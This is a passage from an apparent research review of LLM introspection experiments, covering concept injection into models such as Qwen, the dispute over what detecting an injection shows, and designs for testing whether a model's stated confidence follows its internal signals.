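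Qwen's reports of detecting injected thoughts may partly reflect a general tendency to say "yes". At one layer where detection worked well, Qwen under injection also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate of detecting real injections at that layer, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect. At many other layers, Qwen said that a different model had been injected about as often as it said so of itself.

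### The dispute over what detection shows

Some of the evidence that models have limited access to their own states comes from internal signals that don't appear in their answers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered that nothing had been injected, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald found similar signals in the two models they studied.

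Macar studied the ability in open models, with Lindsey as an adviser, and reports modest detection with no false alarms across several prompts and dialogue formats. The ability was absent from base models, which have only been trained to predict the next token in ordinary text. It appeared during later training on comparisons between better and worse responses. This is some evidence that detection is a specific skill, since a disturbance that simply pushed any model towards "yes" should affect base models too.

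Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a convincing test of introspection must require access to the model's internal state, so that the input alone is not enough to get the right answer. The test must also distinguish a model that represents its own state from one whose state merely affects its output. In one existing type of test, models predict labels derived from their own activations, but classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. The same problem may affect the experiment in which Gemma and Llama learned to predict their own belief dominance scores.

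Singh and colleagues also found that models couldn't reliably tell an injection from a manipulation of the input. A model that detects both as "something odd" may be detecting unusual processing in general. It would still be detecting something about its internal activity, but something much less specific than introspection usually implies.

Shiller reviewed a year of injection research in *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. He describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the case for it without ruling it out. He considers the most capable commercial models the most plausible candidates for introspection, but outsiders can't inject concepts into them, so he thinks researchers inside the companies need to show that their models differ from the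 open ones.

The evidence seems fairly good that some models can crudely detect injected concepts, at some layers and with some prompts. This ability would be of little help in an exposure study, though. An injected concept is an abnormal disturbance, but a claim learned from thousands of documents becomes part of the model's normal processing, so there is no reason to expect a mechanism that detects anomalies to respond to it.

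### Asking a model how sure it is

Stated confidence can still be useful. A model may give lower scores to questions it more often gets wrong, and researchers can check this without assuming any introspection. But the score is also a stated belief, open to the same influences as the answer. A model playing Darwin may sound certain about the aether because Darwin would have been, and a model that has just deferred to a user may sound certain because the user did. Qwen's reports of injection depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt, so researchers may learn little about a model's internal state from a single prompt wording.

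An exposure study should collect the model's stated confidence and its answers in separate runs, since asking about confidence may affect how easily the model changes its answers. It should question the model both in and out of character, and present the claim both as the user's and as a stranger's.

Researchers could also test directly whether the score depends on the internal signal. They would ask a question twice in identical words, pushing the activations for "hockey players hit a ball" towards falsity in one run and in a random direction in the other. A classifier given only the text would predict the same confidence both times, so a lower score after the push towards falsity would be evidence that the score depends on something inside the model.

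The model might still not be introspecting, because weakening the claim could lower the score directly, without the model representing its own uncertainty. For a study of repetition, that matters less than whether the score follows the signal, because a score that does can measure changes in the signal even without introspection.
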